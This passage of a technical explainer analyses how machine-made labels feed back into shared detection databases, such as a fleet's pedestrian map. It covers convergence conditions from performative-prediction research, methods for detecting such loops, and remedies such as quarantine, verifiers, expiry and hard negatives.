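Random noise does not necessarily stop a loop. Khritankov and Pilkevich (2021), in *Existence Conditions for Hidden Feedback Loops in Online Recommender Systems*, simulated a user whose interest in an item rises with each click and falls when the user ignores it. Adding noise that averaged zero slowed the growth in interest but did not stop it. Occasionally resetting the interest to a random starting value did limit it. A 1 per cent chance of a complete reset at each step corresponds to a gain of 0.99 in the gain equation, which keeps the expected interest below 99 times the average step.

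### When retraining settles down

Another line of research asks when retraining stops changing the model. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, studied models whose predictions influence the data that engineers use to train the next version. They call a model stable if retraining it on the data it produces gives the same model back. Whether retraining reaches a stable model depends on three quantities:

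- the sensitivity *ε*, which measures how far the data move when the model changes by a given amount;
- the smoothness *β*, which limits how strongly a change in the data can alter the direction in which training pushes the model;
- the strong convexity *γ*, which measures how steeply the loss curves upwards around the best model, and so how firmly training holds the model in place.

Retraining converges to a single stable model if *ε* is less than *γ*/*β*. Each round multiplies the distance to that model by at most *εβ*/*γ*, so this ratio acts as a loop gain. At a ratio of 0.5, seven rounds are enough to reduce the distance a hundredfold, but at 0.9 it can take 44 rounds.

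A stable model can still be wrong. Suppose a model predicts what share of frames the fleet will record as containing a pedestrian. The true share is 1 per cent, but each percentage point in the prediction adds half a point to the recorded share. With squared error as the loss, *β* and *γ* are both 2, so the limit on *ε* is 1. Here *ε* is 0.5, and retraining converges:

next prediction = 1% + 0.5 × present prediction

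The prediction settles at 2 per cent. It then matches the record perfectly, and both are twice the true figure.

*Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which the only stable model is the worst one available, with the highest loss on the data it produces. This happens once *ε* exceeds half the limit for convergence. As long as *ε* stays below the limit itself, retraining still converges to that model.

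### Thresholds and neural networks

Perdomo and his co-authors show that retraining can fail to converge if any one of their assumptions does not hold. In one example, the outcome is 0 if the model predicts at least 0.5, and 1 if it predicts less. With retraining, the model's predictions then alternate between 1 and 0 forever, and no stable model exists.

A review policy could make errors in a shared database repeatedly disappear and return, instead of levelling off or dying out. Suppose the operator sends someone to check a bus shelter only when the model predicts at least a 50 per cent chance of a pedestrian there. The reviewer deletes the false entries, so the next model predicts a chance of zero. Nobody reviews the shelter in the following round, and the cars fill the database with shadows recorded as pedestrians. The model after that predicts a chance of 100 per cent, which triggers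 another review.

Thresholds like this are common. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites public schools in Wisconsin, where students just below a cutoff in predicted graduation get extra help and graduate at a noticeably higher rate than the model alone would predict. The paper shows that a random mixture of models can be stable even when no single model is. For each prediction, the method randomly picks one of the models produced by a learning algorithm whose average loss approaches that of the best single model in hindsight. The proof needs no assumption about how predictions change the data.

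At the bus shelter, one such algorithm retrains on all past data instead of only the latest round. The predictions then stop swinging wildly and hover around 0.5, sometimes triggering a review and sometimes not. But the mixture still predicts a pedestrian half the time where there is none.

Modern detectors do not meet the original conditions, because a neural network's loss is generally not strongly convex in its weights. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that the convergence guarantee is lost if any of the three assumptions fails. Even without that guarantee, errors do not have to grow. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) proves that retraining can converge without a convex loss, under a somewhat different assumption about how the data change in response to the model.

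### Assumptions that fail in shared databases

| Model | Rates over time | Effect of a change | Stream of inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain equation | Fixed | Proportional | Unchanged |
| Kalal and colleagues | Fixed | Proportional | Same mix of cases |
| Veprikov and colleagues | May vary | Need not be proportional | Fixed in the simulations |
| Perdomo and colleagues | Same response whenever the same model is in use | Limited, without sudden jumps | Changes only with the model |

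Fixed rates are the least realistic assumption, because retraining on false positives makes a confidence filter less effective. A checker that learns from the same database may get worse too. If the precisions of the two checkers fell from 0.8 and 0.9 to 0.5 and 0.45, their sum would drop below one and the errors would start to grow. Even in the sliding-window simulation, the residuals began to shrink at a different rate after about 600 steps, when the share of predictions in the window stopped rising.

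Gain also differs between errors. Suppose a database holds 1,000 false entries, 990 with a gain of 0.3 and 10 with a gain of 1.5, and no other errors enter it. The average gain starts at 0.31, and the total falls to 59 by the fourth round. But by the tenth round it has risen to 577, and nearly all of those errors come from the ten entries with the higher gain. Kim and Moghimi's tree detector showed the first half of this pattern. Its total number of errors fell, but a core of confident errors kept returning.

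If a system has a threshold, the effect of false entries is not proportional to their number. Suppose one false entry raises the prior too little to change any car's report, but two together raise it enough. An isolated error then has a gain of zero and disappears when it expires. But if two cars happen to make the same mistake in the same week, each later car that passes in similar light may add another entry. Two identical shelters with identical detectors could therefore end up with very different records, depending on chance in the first few days.

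The database itself causes some changes in the stream of inputs, as when cars save extra footage wherever it lists a pedestrian. Fybish and Susnjak's review distinguishes these changes from those with outside causes. For example, a run of overcast weeks in November would reduce the number of new shadow entries, and an operator could mistake this drop for a sign that the loop is dying out.

Perdomo and colleagues also assume that the same model always produces the same data. But in a shared database, the data depend on what earlier systems stored. If a fleet reinstalled last year's detector, it could get different detections, because the cars would now be reading this year's map. Farina and Perdomo extend the result to data that depend on every earlier model, and to several learners that influence one another's data. Both extensions fit a shared database better than the original theory, although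 stability still means agreement with the stored data.

### The conditions in words

False positives die out if detectors stop making new ones independently of those already stored and each stored error causes, on average, less than one more per round. If detectors keep making new ones independently but each error causes less than one more, the error share levels off at a value that depends on both rates. If each error causes one or more new ones, the share grows until too few correct entries are left to corrupt or something else in the system changes. If corrections start only above a threshold, the errors may rise and fall indefinitely.

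In a real database, these conditions have to hold separately for each group of similar errors, such as shadows at bus shelters or poles with foliage behind them. They also have to hold when errors are counted using independent evidence, because a model's agreement with its own stored output can improve while the number of false entries grows.

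## How to detect a loop

Operators usually monitor a detector by testing each new version on labels they kept out of its training data. If those labels come from the same database, the test measures agreement with earlier detectors. Suppose the stored labels call half of the shadows at bus shelters pedestrians, and the detector independently does the same. The two then agree on half of the shadows. After a few rounds of retraining, both call 95 per cent of the shadows pedestrians, and they agree on about 90 per cent. The test shows an improvement of 40 points, although the share of shadows that the detector gets right has fallen from 50 per cent to 5. (The misleadingly small residuals in the simulations by Veprikov and colleagues have the same cause.)

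An operator therefore has to find out whether entries are wrong, and whether wrong entries are causing new ones. The operator can find wrong entries by comparing the database with labels made without it. Testing whether those entries cause new ones requires an experiment that changes only the database's contents.

### A sealed reference set

The most dependable check is a set of recordings that people label without seeing any model's output and that nobody uses for training or choosing thresholds. The recordings should come from random times and places, because footage that cars saved where the database listed a pedestrian would already reflect the loop. The labels should also draw on evidence the detector lacks, such as lidar or a visit to the site.

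The operator runs every new detector on the fixed test set and counts false positives and misses separately for each kind of scene. Taori and Hashimoto also used a fixed standard, measuring drift against the original human labels instead of the latest training set. If the detector uses a map, the operator has to run it both with the current map and without one. Otherwise, a good detector could pass the test even though its map is full of phantom pedestrians.

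Such a set is a weak test for scenes it barely covers. If only 4 of its 2,000 frames show a bus shelter in late sun, a detector could get all four wrong and its score would drop by only 0.2 points. The set also becomes outdated as streets change, so the operator needs to add new recordings and report results for the old and new parts separately.

Sealed images can leak into the training data too. *Nucleus-Image* (2026) describes an image generator's training collection, which stores a content hash (a short code computed from the file) for every image. An operator could use such hashes to keep the sealed images out of training, although a resized copy would have a different hash.

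### Random audits

In an audit, people check a random sample of the stored entries. This measures the share of wrong entries directly, and it can reveal kinds of error that nobody thought to include in the reference set.

Reviewers should not see the stored label before they decide. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026) applies this rule to a model that audits machine-written captions. The model receives the image and a list of questions but not the caption, and it answers yes, no or uncertain. The audit reports each type of answer as a share of all questions, so an unclear image does not count in a caption's favour. Hiding the caption prevents anchoring, but the auditing model may still misread the image in the same way as the model that wrote the caption.

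The sample size determines what an audit can show. If 1 per cent of entries were wrong, the chance of finding no errors in a sample of 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. An audit of that size that finds no errors therefore puts the error rate below about 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence.

It takes a larger sample to show that errors are growing. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the error rates at two audits, the number of entries to check in each is

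*n* = 7.85 × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The factor 7.85 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real change (the test's power) and a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm.

| Error rate at first audit | Error rate at second audit | Entries to check in each audit |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8% | About 200 |
| 2% | 4% | About 1,140 |
| 1% | 2% | About 2,300 |
| 2% | 3% | About 3,800 |

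These figures assume that the entries are independent. To save time, reviewers might pick 30 places and check ten entries at each. If the entries at each place are either all correct or all wrong, the 300 entries give only as much information as 30 independent ones, and finding no errors puts the error rate below about 10 per cent instead of 1 per cent.

Audits can also miss errors concentrated in a small group. If 200 of the database's 100,000 entries are shadows at bus shelters, a random sample of 300 has a 55 per cent chance of containing none of them. An operator who suspects a loop there should draw a separate sample from the shelters. No audit of stored detections will find the pedestrians that the cars missed. A rising error rate does not prove a loop either, because low winter sun or a new camera could also produce more false detections.

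### Training with and without machine-made entries

*Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* (Wager, Chamandy and colleagues, 2013) defines feedback causally, as the difference between the prediction a model makes and the one it would have made if it had never published any predictions. The paper's example is a search engine that features results its classifier predicts to be news. Featured results attract more clicks, the clicks raise the classifier's prediction, and the engine features those results even more.

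To measure the loop gain through training, engineers can train one detector with the machine-made entries and another without them, then test both on fresh recordings. Suppose lidar shows that 100,000 new frames are empty. The detector trained with the entries reports pedestrians in 600 of them, and the other in 450. The entries therefore cause 150 extra false detections per 100,000 frames. A fleet that records a million frames a round and stores every detection would gain 1,500 false entries this way. If the training set contained 2,000 false entries, the loop gain through training would be 0.75.

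But leaving out all the machine-made entries also removes many correct labels, and the second detector may make more mistakes because it has less to learn from. The comparison would then understate the harm. To separate the two effects, engineers can train a third detector on the same images with human labels, or remove only the entries that an audit found to be false. They should also train each version several times, since results vary with the random starting weights.

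Paired training covers only one round and does not test the map. In the driving-image experiments described earlier, deleting the false detections changed the score by only about half a point. A short test could therefore miss a small group of errors that grows with each retraining.

The method also requires a record of which entries a machine made. *Nucleus-Image* describes a collection that tags every caption with its provenance. The collection's metadata are stored in fixed snapshots, with a list of the rows and columns available to each training run. With such records, engineers could rebuild an old training set and repeat the training without the machine-made labels.

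### Hiding an entry

When a system reads a map or memory directly, the operator can hide an entry and see whether the detection persists. Suppose a random half of the passing cars can read the entry for the phantom pedestrian at the bus shelter. If 40 of 100 cars with the entry report a pedestrian, and 10 of 100 without it do the same, the entry causes about 30 of the 40 reports and the detector itself produces the other 10.

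Hiding an entry could be dangerous if the entry is correct. A safer test is to replay recorded sensor data with and without the entry, which also keeps everything else the same between the two runs. But a replay doesn't capture how the entry changes what the cars record, such as extra footage.

A detection that disappears when the map entry is hidden may still be correct. A car may recognise a real pedestrian in fog only because the map raised its prior, so the operator still needs independent evidence of whether anyone was there. A false detection can also persist after the entry is hidden, because a copy remains or the detector learned the error in training. In a map of learned features, the operator would have to hide the whole tile.

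Some models are too deeply built into other software to switch off. Wager and colleagues point out that it may not even be clear what the rest of the system should do without them. They instead add a little random noise to each published prediction and check whether later predictions move with it. The noise comes from a random number generator, so it can affect later predictions only through feedback. In the simplest case,

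next prediction = prediction without feedback + *β* × published prediction

and a regression of the next predictions on the noise gives an estimate of *β*, which acts as a loop gain. The typical error of the estimate is

natural variation / (size of noise × √*n*)

where *n* is the number of predictions. If predictions vary by 0.5 for other reasons and the noise is 0.1, then 10,000 predictions give a typical error of 0.05, and a *β* of 0.3 would stand out clearly. With half the noise, it would take four times as many predictions. As *Teaching Statistics at Google Scale* (2015) explains, more noise makes feedback easier to measure but lowers the quality of the predictions that people use.

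Wager and colleagues tried a more general version on a search engine's classifier, using about 100,000 examples from its logs. They added artificial feedback according to half a dozen rules, and the method recovered the feedback's approximate shape even though the rules did not fit the equation. However, they had specified where to expect a sudden jump. Because the feedback was simulated, the test does not show how well the method would find an unknown loop in a live system.

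The method cannot detect feedback that raises every prediction by the same amount. It would also work poorly in a fleet that stores only yes or no. A little noise would change the answer only for scores close to the threshold, so it would provide almost no information about the confident errors that are most likely to persist.

### Tracing an entry's support

Provenance records can show how many observations actually support an entry. For each report, the operator needs the original sensor data, the detector version, and a list of the stored entries the car had read. The operator then traces each report back and works out how much of its support came from each observation.

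Suppose five cars report a pedestrian at the bus shelter. The first relied on its own camera. The other four had read the first car's report, and replays without the map show that it supplied three-quarters of their evidence. The first car's observation then accounts for its own report and three-quarters of each of the others, or 4 of the 5 units of support. That is a share of 80 per cent, and each of the other four observations has 5 per cent. One way to turn such shares into an equivalent number of equal observations is to divide one by the sum of their squares:

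1 / (0.8² + 4 × 0.05²) = 1.5

The five reports count as about one and a half observations. Even that may be too high, because a record of what each car read from the database would not show whether all five had misread the same shadow. A high share also does not make an entry false, since a single observation can be right.

Version numbers matter because entries change. Goudey and colleagues found that a tenth of the documented GenBank labels pointed to a source that was no longer active. The true share is probably higher, because many records did not state which version of the source they had used, so nobody could tell whether it had changed.

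*Embedding Provenance in Computer Vision Datasets with JSON-LD* (2026) proposes storing each image's history inside the image file, including how and when someone collected, resized and labelled it. The usual documentation describes only the dataset as a whole. A record in the file stays with the image when somebody copies it to another dataset, unless software removes the record. A separate table is harder to lose by accident, but people who copy only the images leave it behind.

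### Marking what models produce

A developer who collects data from the web has no access to other people's records, but can mark a model's output to recognise it later. In an early case mentioned by Taori and Hashimoto, Google researchers worried that their translation model was training on its own translations from the web, so they began to watermark its output.

For images, one option is a content credential, a signed record attached to the file of where the image came from and how it has changed. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that these credentials are optional and that screenshots, re-encoding and most uploads remove them. A missing credential is therefore not evidence of where an image came from. Credentials are also rare. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials*, a survey by a standards body for the news media, found them on 15 of 6,845 images in July 2026,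 or 0.22 per cent.

Labels on social media are an incomplete substitute. The online publication Indicator posted 516 AI-generated images and videos on five large platforms, which correctly labelled only 169 of them. In a second audit in March 2026, Indicator found that every platform except Instagram had improved. LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything from OpenAI's models correctly, according to a summary by IPTC.

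An invisible watermark is part of the image itself, so it can survive changes that remove an attached credential. In *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) recommend using both, with an identifier in the watermark for finding a lost credential. They also warn that a valid credential does not prove that the content is true. This matters for detection databases, where the image is usually genuine and the label is wrong. A real photograph of a shadow would have a valid credential even if the shadow were mislabeled.

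#### Do watermarks survive training?

Researchers call a watermark "radioactive" if it carries over into the output of a second model trained on marked images. *Radioactive Watermarks in Diffusion and Autoregressive Image Generative Models* (Meintz, Dubiński and colleagues, 2025) tested for this with detectors set to flag 1 per cent of unmarked images, so a detection rate of 1 per cent is no better than chance.

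| Second model | Watermark | Found in first model's images | Found in second model's images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion model working on compressed images | Three existing methods | 100% | 1% |
| Diffusion model working on pixels | Tree-Ring, an existing method | 100% | 80% |
| Autoregressive model, which builds an image piece by piece | The researchers' own method | 90–97% | 29–38% |

The models that work on compressed images, such as Stable Diffusion, lost the mark completely. Even training one of them 800 times on a single marked image did not preserve it. Meintz and colleagues conclude that training erased the three marks by adding noise to the compressed images and teaching the model to remove it. The pixel-based model kept the mark, but it made images only 32 pixels wide.

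Newer watermarks have done better. *BitMark* (2025) reports a detection rate of 96.9 per cent in images from a Stable Diffusion 2.1 model trained on marked images from another model. Its method slightly changes both the fine detail and the larger features throughout an image. *HMARK* (2025) describes a mark in the meaning of an image instead of its pixels, on the theory that a diffusion model learns meaning and will pass it on. *SERUM* (Kociszewski, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2026) adds a fixed pattern to the random noise from which a diffusion model starts each image, and reports that the pattern remains detectable in the output of models trained on marked images.

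The earlier failures were therefore due to the particular marks used, and marks can survive this kind of training. But such experiments mostly adapt an existing model to a set of marked images. A collection from the web would mix marked images with many unmarked ones, so a second model would probably pick up a weaker mark.

False alarms can also outnumber correct detections when marks are rare. Suppose 10,000 of a million collected images are marked, and a detector finds 97 per cent of them but also flags 1 per cent of the rest. It flags 9,700 marked images and 9,900 unmarked ones. A developer with plenty of images could discard all the flagged ones, but a flag would be poor evidence that any one image is marked.

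Labels on genuine photographs need a different kind of mark. An operator could add a field that names the detector, or round the coordinates of each machine-drawn box in a secret pattern that would survive if someone deleted the field. Researchers were able to recognise copied protein labels by an accidental mark, the misspelling "Putaitve".

### Automatic searches for wrong labels

Checking labels by hand is slow, so many engineers use software to find suspicious ones. A common method, confident learning, divides the data into parts and scores each image with a model trained on the other parts, so that an image's own label doesn't affect its scores. For each class, it then averages the scores for that class across the images labelled with it. If an image labelled "pedestrian" scores higher for "background" than the average image labelled "background" does, the method flags the label as a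 probable error.

This method works well for random mistakes. Suppose annotators correctly label 19 of 20 shadows "background" but mislabel one "pedestrian". A model trained on the others gives the mislabeled shadow a background score of 0.95. If the average score for background images is 0.9, the method flags the shadow.

In a false-positive loop, wrong labels outnumber correct ones. The detector has labelled 19 shadows "pedestrian", and a person has labelled another "background". The model now gives all 20 a high pedestrian score, so the method accepts the 19 wrong labels and flags the only correct one. If engineers let the software fix the labels automatically, it will remove the last evidence against the error.

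The method assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends on an object's class and not on the individual image. Random slips roughly fit this assumption, but the errors of a detector that mislabels nearly every shadow at a certain angle do not. Other methods compare each label with those of similar images, or look for labels that a model is slow to learn. These methods also struggle with repeated errors, which match their neighbours and are easy to learn. This is consistent with the hospital researchers' difficulty finding the loop's errors in income and credit data.

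Goudey and colleagues give an example of the problem from genetic databases, in which six of eight very similar protein records are labelled as roundworm and two as human. The two human labels look wrong, but outlier searches typically flag labels that make up a very small share of a group, as little as 1 per cent, so they could miss two out of eight. They propose adding other evidence, such as the quality of each sequence and records from databases with different curators.

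Goudey and colleagues also tried a search that does not depend on the majority. They compared 10.6 million bacterial proteins with about 11,400 whose functions had been confirmed in the laboratory. For 19 per cent of the 10.6 million, no confirmed protein with the same labelled function had a sequence more than 35 per cent identical. These labels have little independent support, though they are not necessarily wrong, and the researchers recommend relabelling the proteins.

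An operator could look for false positives in images by measuring how closely each machine-labelled pedestrian resembles its best match among those confirmed by a person or another sensor. This would find unusual shadows mistaken for pedestrians more easily than shadows that look very much like people. To find the lifelike ones, the operator would do better to look for places where the camera and the lidar disagree.

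### Warning signs

Some patterns in ordinary logs are good reasons to run one of these tests, although each has innocent explanations.

- Detections increase at one place while an independent sensor shows no change. The cause could be a loop, but also a diversion that sends more cars past the spot, so the operator should first divide the detections by the number of passes.
- Scores rise for a group of similar detections although nobody has added new human labels. The detector may be repeating its own labels, or it may have become better at recognising that group from related images.
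- A detector improves on labels from the database but not on the reference set. It may be learning the database's errors, or the reference set may contain too few of the scenes in which it has improved.
- Many cars confirm a new entry within hours, after months without a report. They may be repeating the first car's mistake, or roadworks may have brought real pedestrians to the verge.
- Detections drop while the map is offline. An outage is an accidental removal test, but without a random choice of cars. If the map failed on a rainy afternoon, there may simply have been no shadow.

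## How to damp a loop and remove what it has stored

An operator who has found a loop can delete the errors already stored, reduce the rate at which they cause new ones, or do both. Deletion alone works only temporarily. Suppose the loop gain is 0.9 and detectors add 1 percentage point to the error share each round whatever the database contains, so the share has settled at 10 per cent. If the operator deletes every false entry and changes nothing else, the share is back above 5 per cent after seven rounds. If the operator instead lowers the gain to 0.5 and deletes nothing, the share falls to about 2.3 per cent in five rounds.

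In the earlier map example, 40 cars read each false entry, a fifth of them passed in the right light, a quarter of those repeated the error, and reviewers let 60 per cent of the repeats into the database. The table changes one factor at a time, again with invented figures.

| Change | Calculation | Loop gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 × 1/5 × 1/4 × 0.6 | 1.2 |
| A lidar check replaces the reviewers and wrongly passes 2% of the repeats | 40 × 1/5 × 1/4 × 0.02 | 0.04 |
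| Entries expire after 20 cars have read them | 20 × 1/5 × 1/4 × 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Retraining makes cars half as likely to repeat the error | 40 × 1/5 × 1/8 × 0.6 | 0.6 |

### Writing: quarantine and independent evidence

A quarantined entry sits in a part of the database that cars and training jobs cannot read, and it leaves only when independent evidence confirms it. Its gain is zero until then. Quarantine also improves the evidence, because cars that pass the bus shelter in the meantime cannot have read the entry.

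Entries should be released only when a different kind of evidence confirms them, such as another sensor or a person who has not seen the stored label, because more camera reports may repeat the same mistake. Suppose the quarantine holds 1,000 false pedestrians and 500 real ones, and lidar confirms 2 per cent of the false ones and 90 per cent of the real ones. The database receives 20 false entries and 450 real ones. Precision rises from 33 to 96 per cent, but the database misses 50 real pedestrians.

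Waiting for confirmation also delays warnings about real hazards. A ladder that has fallen onto a motorway matters most in the first ten minutes. An operator could publish urgent entries immediately as short-lived warnings but keep them out of the permanent map and the training set until something confirms them.

Roth and Bischof, in *Conservative learning for learning object detectors*, tested a rule of this kind on a camera in a corridor near a coffee machine. A motion detector picked out moving shapes with roughly the proportions of a person, and about 10 per cent of these were false. They used the shapes to train a detector and a second model that learned only what people look like. The second model reconstructed each detected patch of the image from what it had learned, which works well for a person and badly for a piece of wall. A patch became a positive example if the reconstruction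 closely matched both its appearance and its outline, and a negative example if it matched both badly. Most patches fell in between, and the system ignored them.

| Training data | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Everything the motion detector found | 97.4% | 27.5% |
| The same, with the motion detector's errors filtered out | 91.9% | 57.4% |
| Verified examples from new footage added | 93.6% | 94.8% |

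A version that learned continuously from the video did slightly worse, with 86 to 88 per cent recall and 88 to 90 per cent precision. Around the 900th frame its performance dropped suddenly because it had begun to report one patch of background as a person throughout the test footage. The next update corrected the error.

These gains are large, but they come from 300 test frames of one corridor. The second model's evidence was also only partly independent, since the model learned from the same camera and motion detector. A person's shadow moves and has a person's outline, so it could pass two of the checks.

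### How good a verifier has to be

Most operators cannot put a second sensor behind every label, so they use another model or a person as a verifier. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, worked out how good the verifier must be for training on machine-made labels to succeed. Let *p* be the share of machine labels that are wrong, *φ* the chance that the verifier keeps a correct label, and *ψ* the chance that it keeps a wrong one. Training succeeds if

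*p* < 1 / (1 + *ψ*/*φ*)

The condition means that correct labels must outnumber wrong ones after the check. The verifier keeps (1 − *p*)*φ* correct labels and *pψ* wrong ones, so the limit is where these are equal.

| Keeps correct labels | Keeps wrong labels | Highest tolerable share of wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% (no check) | 50% |
| 90% | 50% | 64% |
| 90% | 10% | 90% |
| 90% | 1% | 99% |

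The theorem describes simple two-class classifiers with unlimited data. Under those conditions, the trained model changes abruptly at the limit, from always being right just below it to learning the opposite of the truth just above it. With limited data, the change is gradual. In one set of simulations, a weak verifier gave its best results with about 10,000 selected examples, and training on more of them made the model worse.

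Only the ratio of the two rates matters for the limit, so a verifier may discard many correct labels as long as it discards wrong ones much more often. But the ratio can be good on average and bad in particular places. If 95 per cent of the labels on shadows at bus shelters are wrong, the verifier must be more than 19 times as likely to keep a correct label there as a wrong one. A verifier that mistakes the same shadows for pedestrians will keep wrong labels there more often than correct ones, however well it performs on the rest of the city.

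Feng and colleagues tested the theory on a neural network that calculates eigenvalues, numbers that characterise a matrix. Only about 20 per cent of its answers were within 1 per cent of the correct values. New networks trained on ten million of its unchecked answers did worse than the original, which had learned from 200,000 correct ones. When a perfect verifier checked the answers, accuracy nearly doubled.

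Imperfect verifiers helped too. The new network overtook the original when the limit in the formula reached about 65 per cent, which corresponds to a verifier that keeps all the correct answers and about 54 per cent of the wrong ones. The paper describes 65 per cent as close to the original network's error rate, but that network was right 20 per cent of the time, so its error rate was 80 per cent. The verifiers therefore did better than the theory predicts, perhaps because wrong eigenvalues differ from one another. Wrong labels for a shadow are all "pedestrian", so a detector probably wouldn't benefit in this way.

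The same experiments show that a model's own confidence is a poor verifier. When the network produced 50 candidate answers for each problem, at least one was right for 60 per cent of problems, but the one it rated most likely was right for only 19 per cent.

A stronger model is not always a better verifier. Feng and colleagues had Llama 2, an older Meta language model, summarise news articles, and then selected summaries for training a new copy of it. Summaries picked by Llama 3 were about as useful as a random selection, although Llama 3 wrote better summaries itself. Summaries that Llama 2 picked from its own work produced a better model than the original. Feng and colleagues suggest that Llama 2 tended to pick examples that were easy to learn, and that the new articles added information. Copying this method is risky for an operator, because a detector that picks its own easiest examples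 will keep confident errors. The more useful lesson is to measure *φ* and *ψ* on a sample with known labels before training.

### What a verifier does over many rounds

A verifier that helps at first may do harm later. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies models that repeatedly generate data, discard what a verifier rejects and retrain on the rest. It proves for linear regression that, if the amount of data keeps growing, such a model converges to the estimate built into the verifier, whether or not that estimate is correct.

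For example, suppose 10 per cent of frames contain a pedestrian, the verifier's decisions imply 12 per cent, and each round halves the gap between the model's estimate and the verifier's. A model that starts at 9 per cent moves to 10.5, then 11.25, then about 11.6. Its error falls from 1 point to 0.5 in the first round, so an operator who tested only that round would conclude that the verifier works, but in later rounds the error climbs towards 2 points.

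In the proof, the verifier's strictness affects only how fast the model reaches its endpoint, and the endpoint itself depends on the verifier's bias. Replacing a lenient verifier with a strict one that misclassifies the same shadows would therefore lead to the same result sooner.

Yi and colleagues also trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it for 40 rounds on its own output, keeping only the 10% of images of each digit that a verifier rated most realistic. The best score for distance from real images was 21.2 (lower is better), compared with 17.6 for a generator trained on all 60,000 real digits. Without a verifier, the images deteriorated badly. With weaker verifiers, trained on fewer real images, the improvements stopped early or reversed. Most of the information in the best result came from the verifier, which was trained on all 60,000 digits, while the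 generator started with 500.

In these experiments, each round discarded the earlier data. If an operator keeps human-labelled data in the training set, the model should stay somewhere between what those labels and the verifier would each produce alone. The proof also assumes that a single correct model exists, which is doubtful for open-ended images and text.

### Storing probabilities

If a detector gives a shadow a score of 0.72 for "pedestrian", the database can store that score instead of the label. Training then pulls the next detector's score towards 0.72 rather than 1, so the false positive's score at least does not rise from one round to the next. This is similar to sampling labels instead of picking the most likely one.

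Storing a probability with each entry takes a little extra space and works only as well as the detector's scores. If a detector mistakes a shadow for an object and scores it 0.99, the database will store 0.99. Probabilities also have to fall as entries pass from one system to the next. Goudey and colleagues note that uncertainty compounds at each copying step in genetic databases. If an entry is 90 per cent likely to be right and copying is accurate 90 per cent of the time, the copy's probability should be about 81 per cent.

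### Storing absences and letting entries expire

A false entry can lose credibility only if the database records when cars detect nothing there. Suppose the map gives a 90 per cent probability, or odds of 9 to 1, that there is an object on the verge. A car whose detector would miss a real object half the time scans the verge and detects nothing. That result is half as likely if an object is there as if the verge is empty, so it halves the odds. Four such passes reduce the odds to 0.56 to 1, a probability of 36 per cent.

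Later passes can correct a false entry only if each car estimates what is there without using the map. A car that reads the entry first may interpret an unclear patch of verge as a probable object and upload an estimate barely lower than the stored one.

| Each pass cuts the odds by | Passes until 90% falls below 50% | Passes until 99% falls below 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 7 |
| 20% | 10 | 21 |
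| 10% | 21 | 44 |
| 5% | 43 | 90 |

Some passes will also produce new false reports. If each report triples the odds and each empty pass halves them, the entry tends to grow stronger once more than about 39 per cent of passes produce a report. Hiding the entry from a random share of cars would keep some of the evidence free of its influence, but those cars would lose the benefit of the map if the entry is right.

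The database should count a missing detection as evidence that an object is gone only if the car had a clear view of the spot. A car behind a lorry also reports nothing, and if the database treats that as evidence that the verge is empty, it will gradually erase real objects.

Expiry, a cruder measure, deletes an entry after a set time or number of passes unless new evidence renews it. This lowers the gain because fewer cars read each error, provided that repeats of the entry don't count as new evidence. Deleting records at random is not enough, since it did not stop the runaway in the policing simulation. The driving agent is better evidence for expiry, since it performed almost as well after researchers deleted the records it rarely used.

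A time limit deletes entries for real objects on quiet roads before anyone has checked them. A 30-day limit allows thousands of passes on a city street and perhaps one on a mountain road, so an operator would do better to count passes with a clear view instead of days.

### Learning: human labels, hard negatives and regularisation

Adding human labels is the most predictable way to lower the gain for a training set. Under Taori and Hashimoto's assumptions, the gain is the model's share of the new labels. An operator with 4,000 machine labels per round needs 1,000 human labels for a gain of 0.8 and 4,000 for a gain of 0.5. Combining 1,000 human labels with only 1,000 of the machine labels would also lower the gain to 0.5, but the training set would be smaller.

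Yi and colleagues review research in which keeping old data, or mixing in fresh real data, stabilised repeated training. They also cite a study in which even a small share of synthetic data was harmful. In a detection database, the value of human labels depends heavily on which scenes they cover. For example, a thousand labelled frames of empty motorway do little to correct a detector that misidentifies bus shelters.

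Hard negatives add labels where the detector makes mistakes. Roth and Bischof describe the standard procedure, which starts with images known not to contain the object. Any detection in such an image must be false, so engineers add it to the training set as a negative example, retrain the detector and repeat the process. For the fleet, lidar could identify the empty images. Each time the detector reported the shadow in one of them, the training set would gain a correctly labelled shadow, so the loop would work against the error.

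The evidence for hard negatives is good. They accounted for part of the improvement in the corridor, and they made SAM 3 much better at deciding whether an object was present. But an "empty" image may contain a person the lidar missed, and training on that image then teaches the detector to ignore someone it had correctly detected.

Regularisation, which keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely, requires few resources and limited the damage in the hospital simulations. It slows the deterioration but doesn't supply correct labels. Engineers can also train a detector to rely less on its map by including some wrong maps in training, as Monninger and colleagues did, though this makes the detector slightly less accurate when the map is right.

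### Removing entries and their descendants

To remove a false entry, the operator first has to stop the systems that are still writing it, then use provenance records to find what it has influenced. The entry's descendants include detections by cars that had read it, training sets that contained any of those detections, models trained on those sets, and labels those models produced. Deleting every descendant would discard correct entries too, because a car that read the false entry may also have had a clear lidar reading of a real person. The operator can instead recalculate each descendant's probability without the false entry and delete only those that no longer have enough support.

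Deleting a wrong label also gives the detector no correct example to learn from. Suppose a training set contains 1,000 shadows wrongly labelled "pedestrian" and 100 labelled correctly, and that the detector follows the majority. Deleting 800 of the wrong labels leaves 200 wrong and 100 correct, so the detector still reports shadows as pedestrians. The operator would have to delete more than 900 to change that. Correcting 451 labels would be enough, because each correction removes a wrong example and adds a right one.

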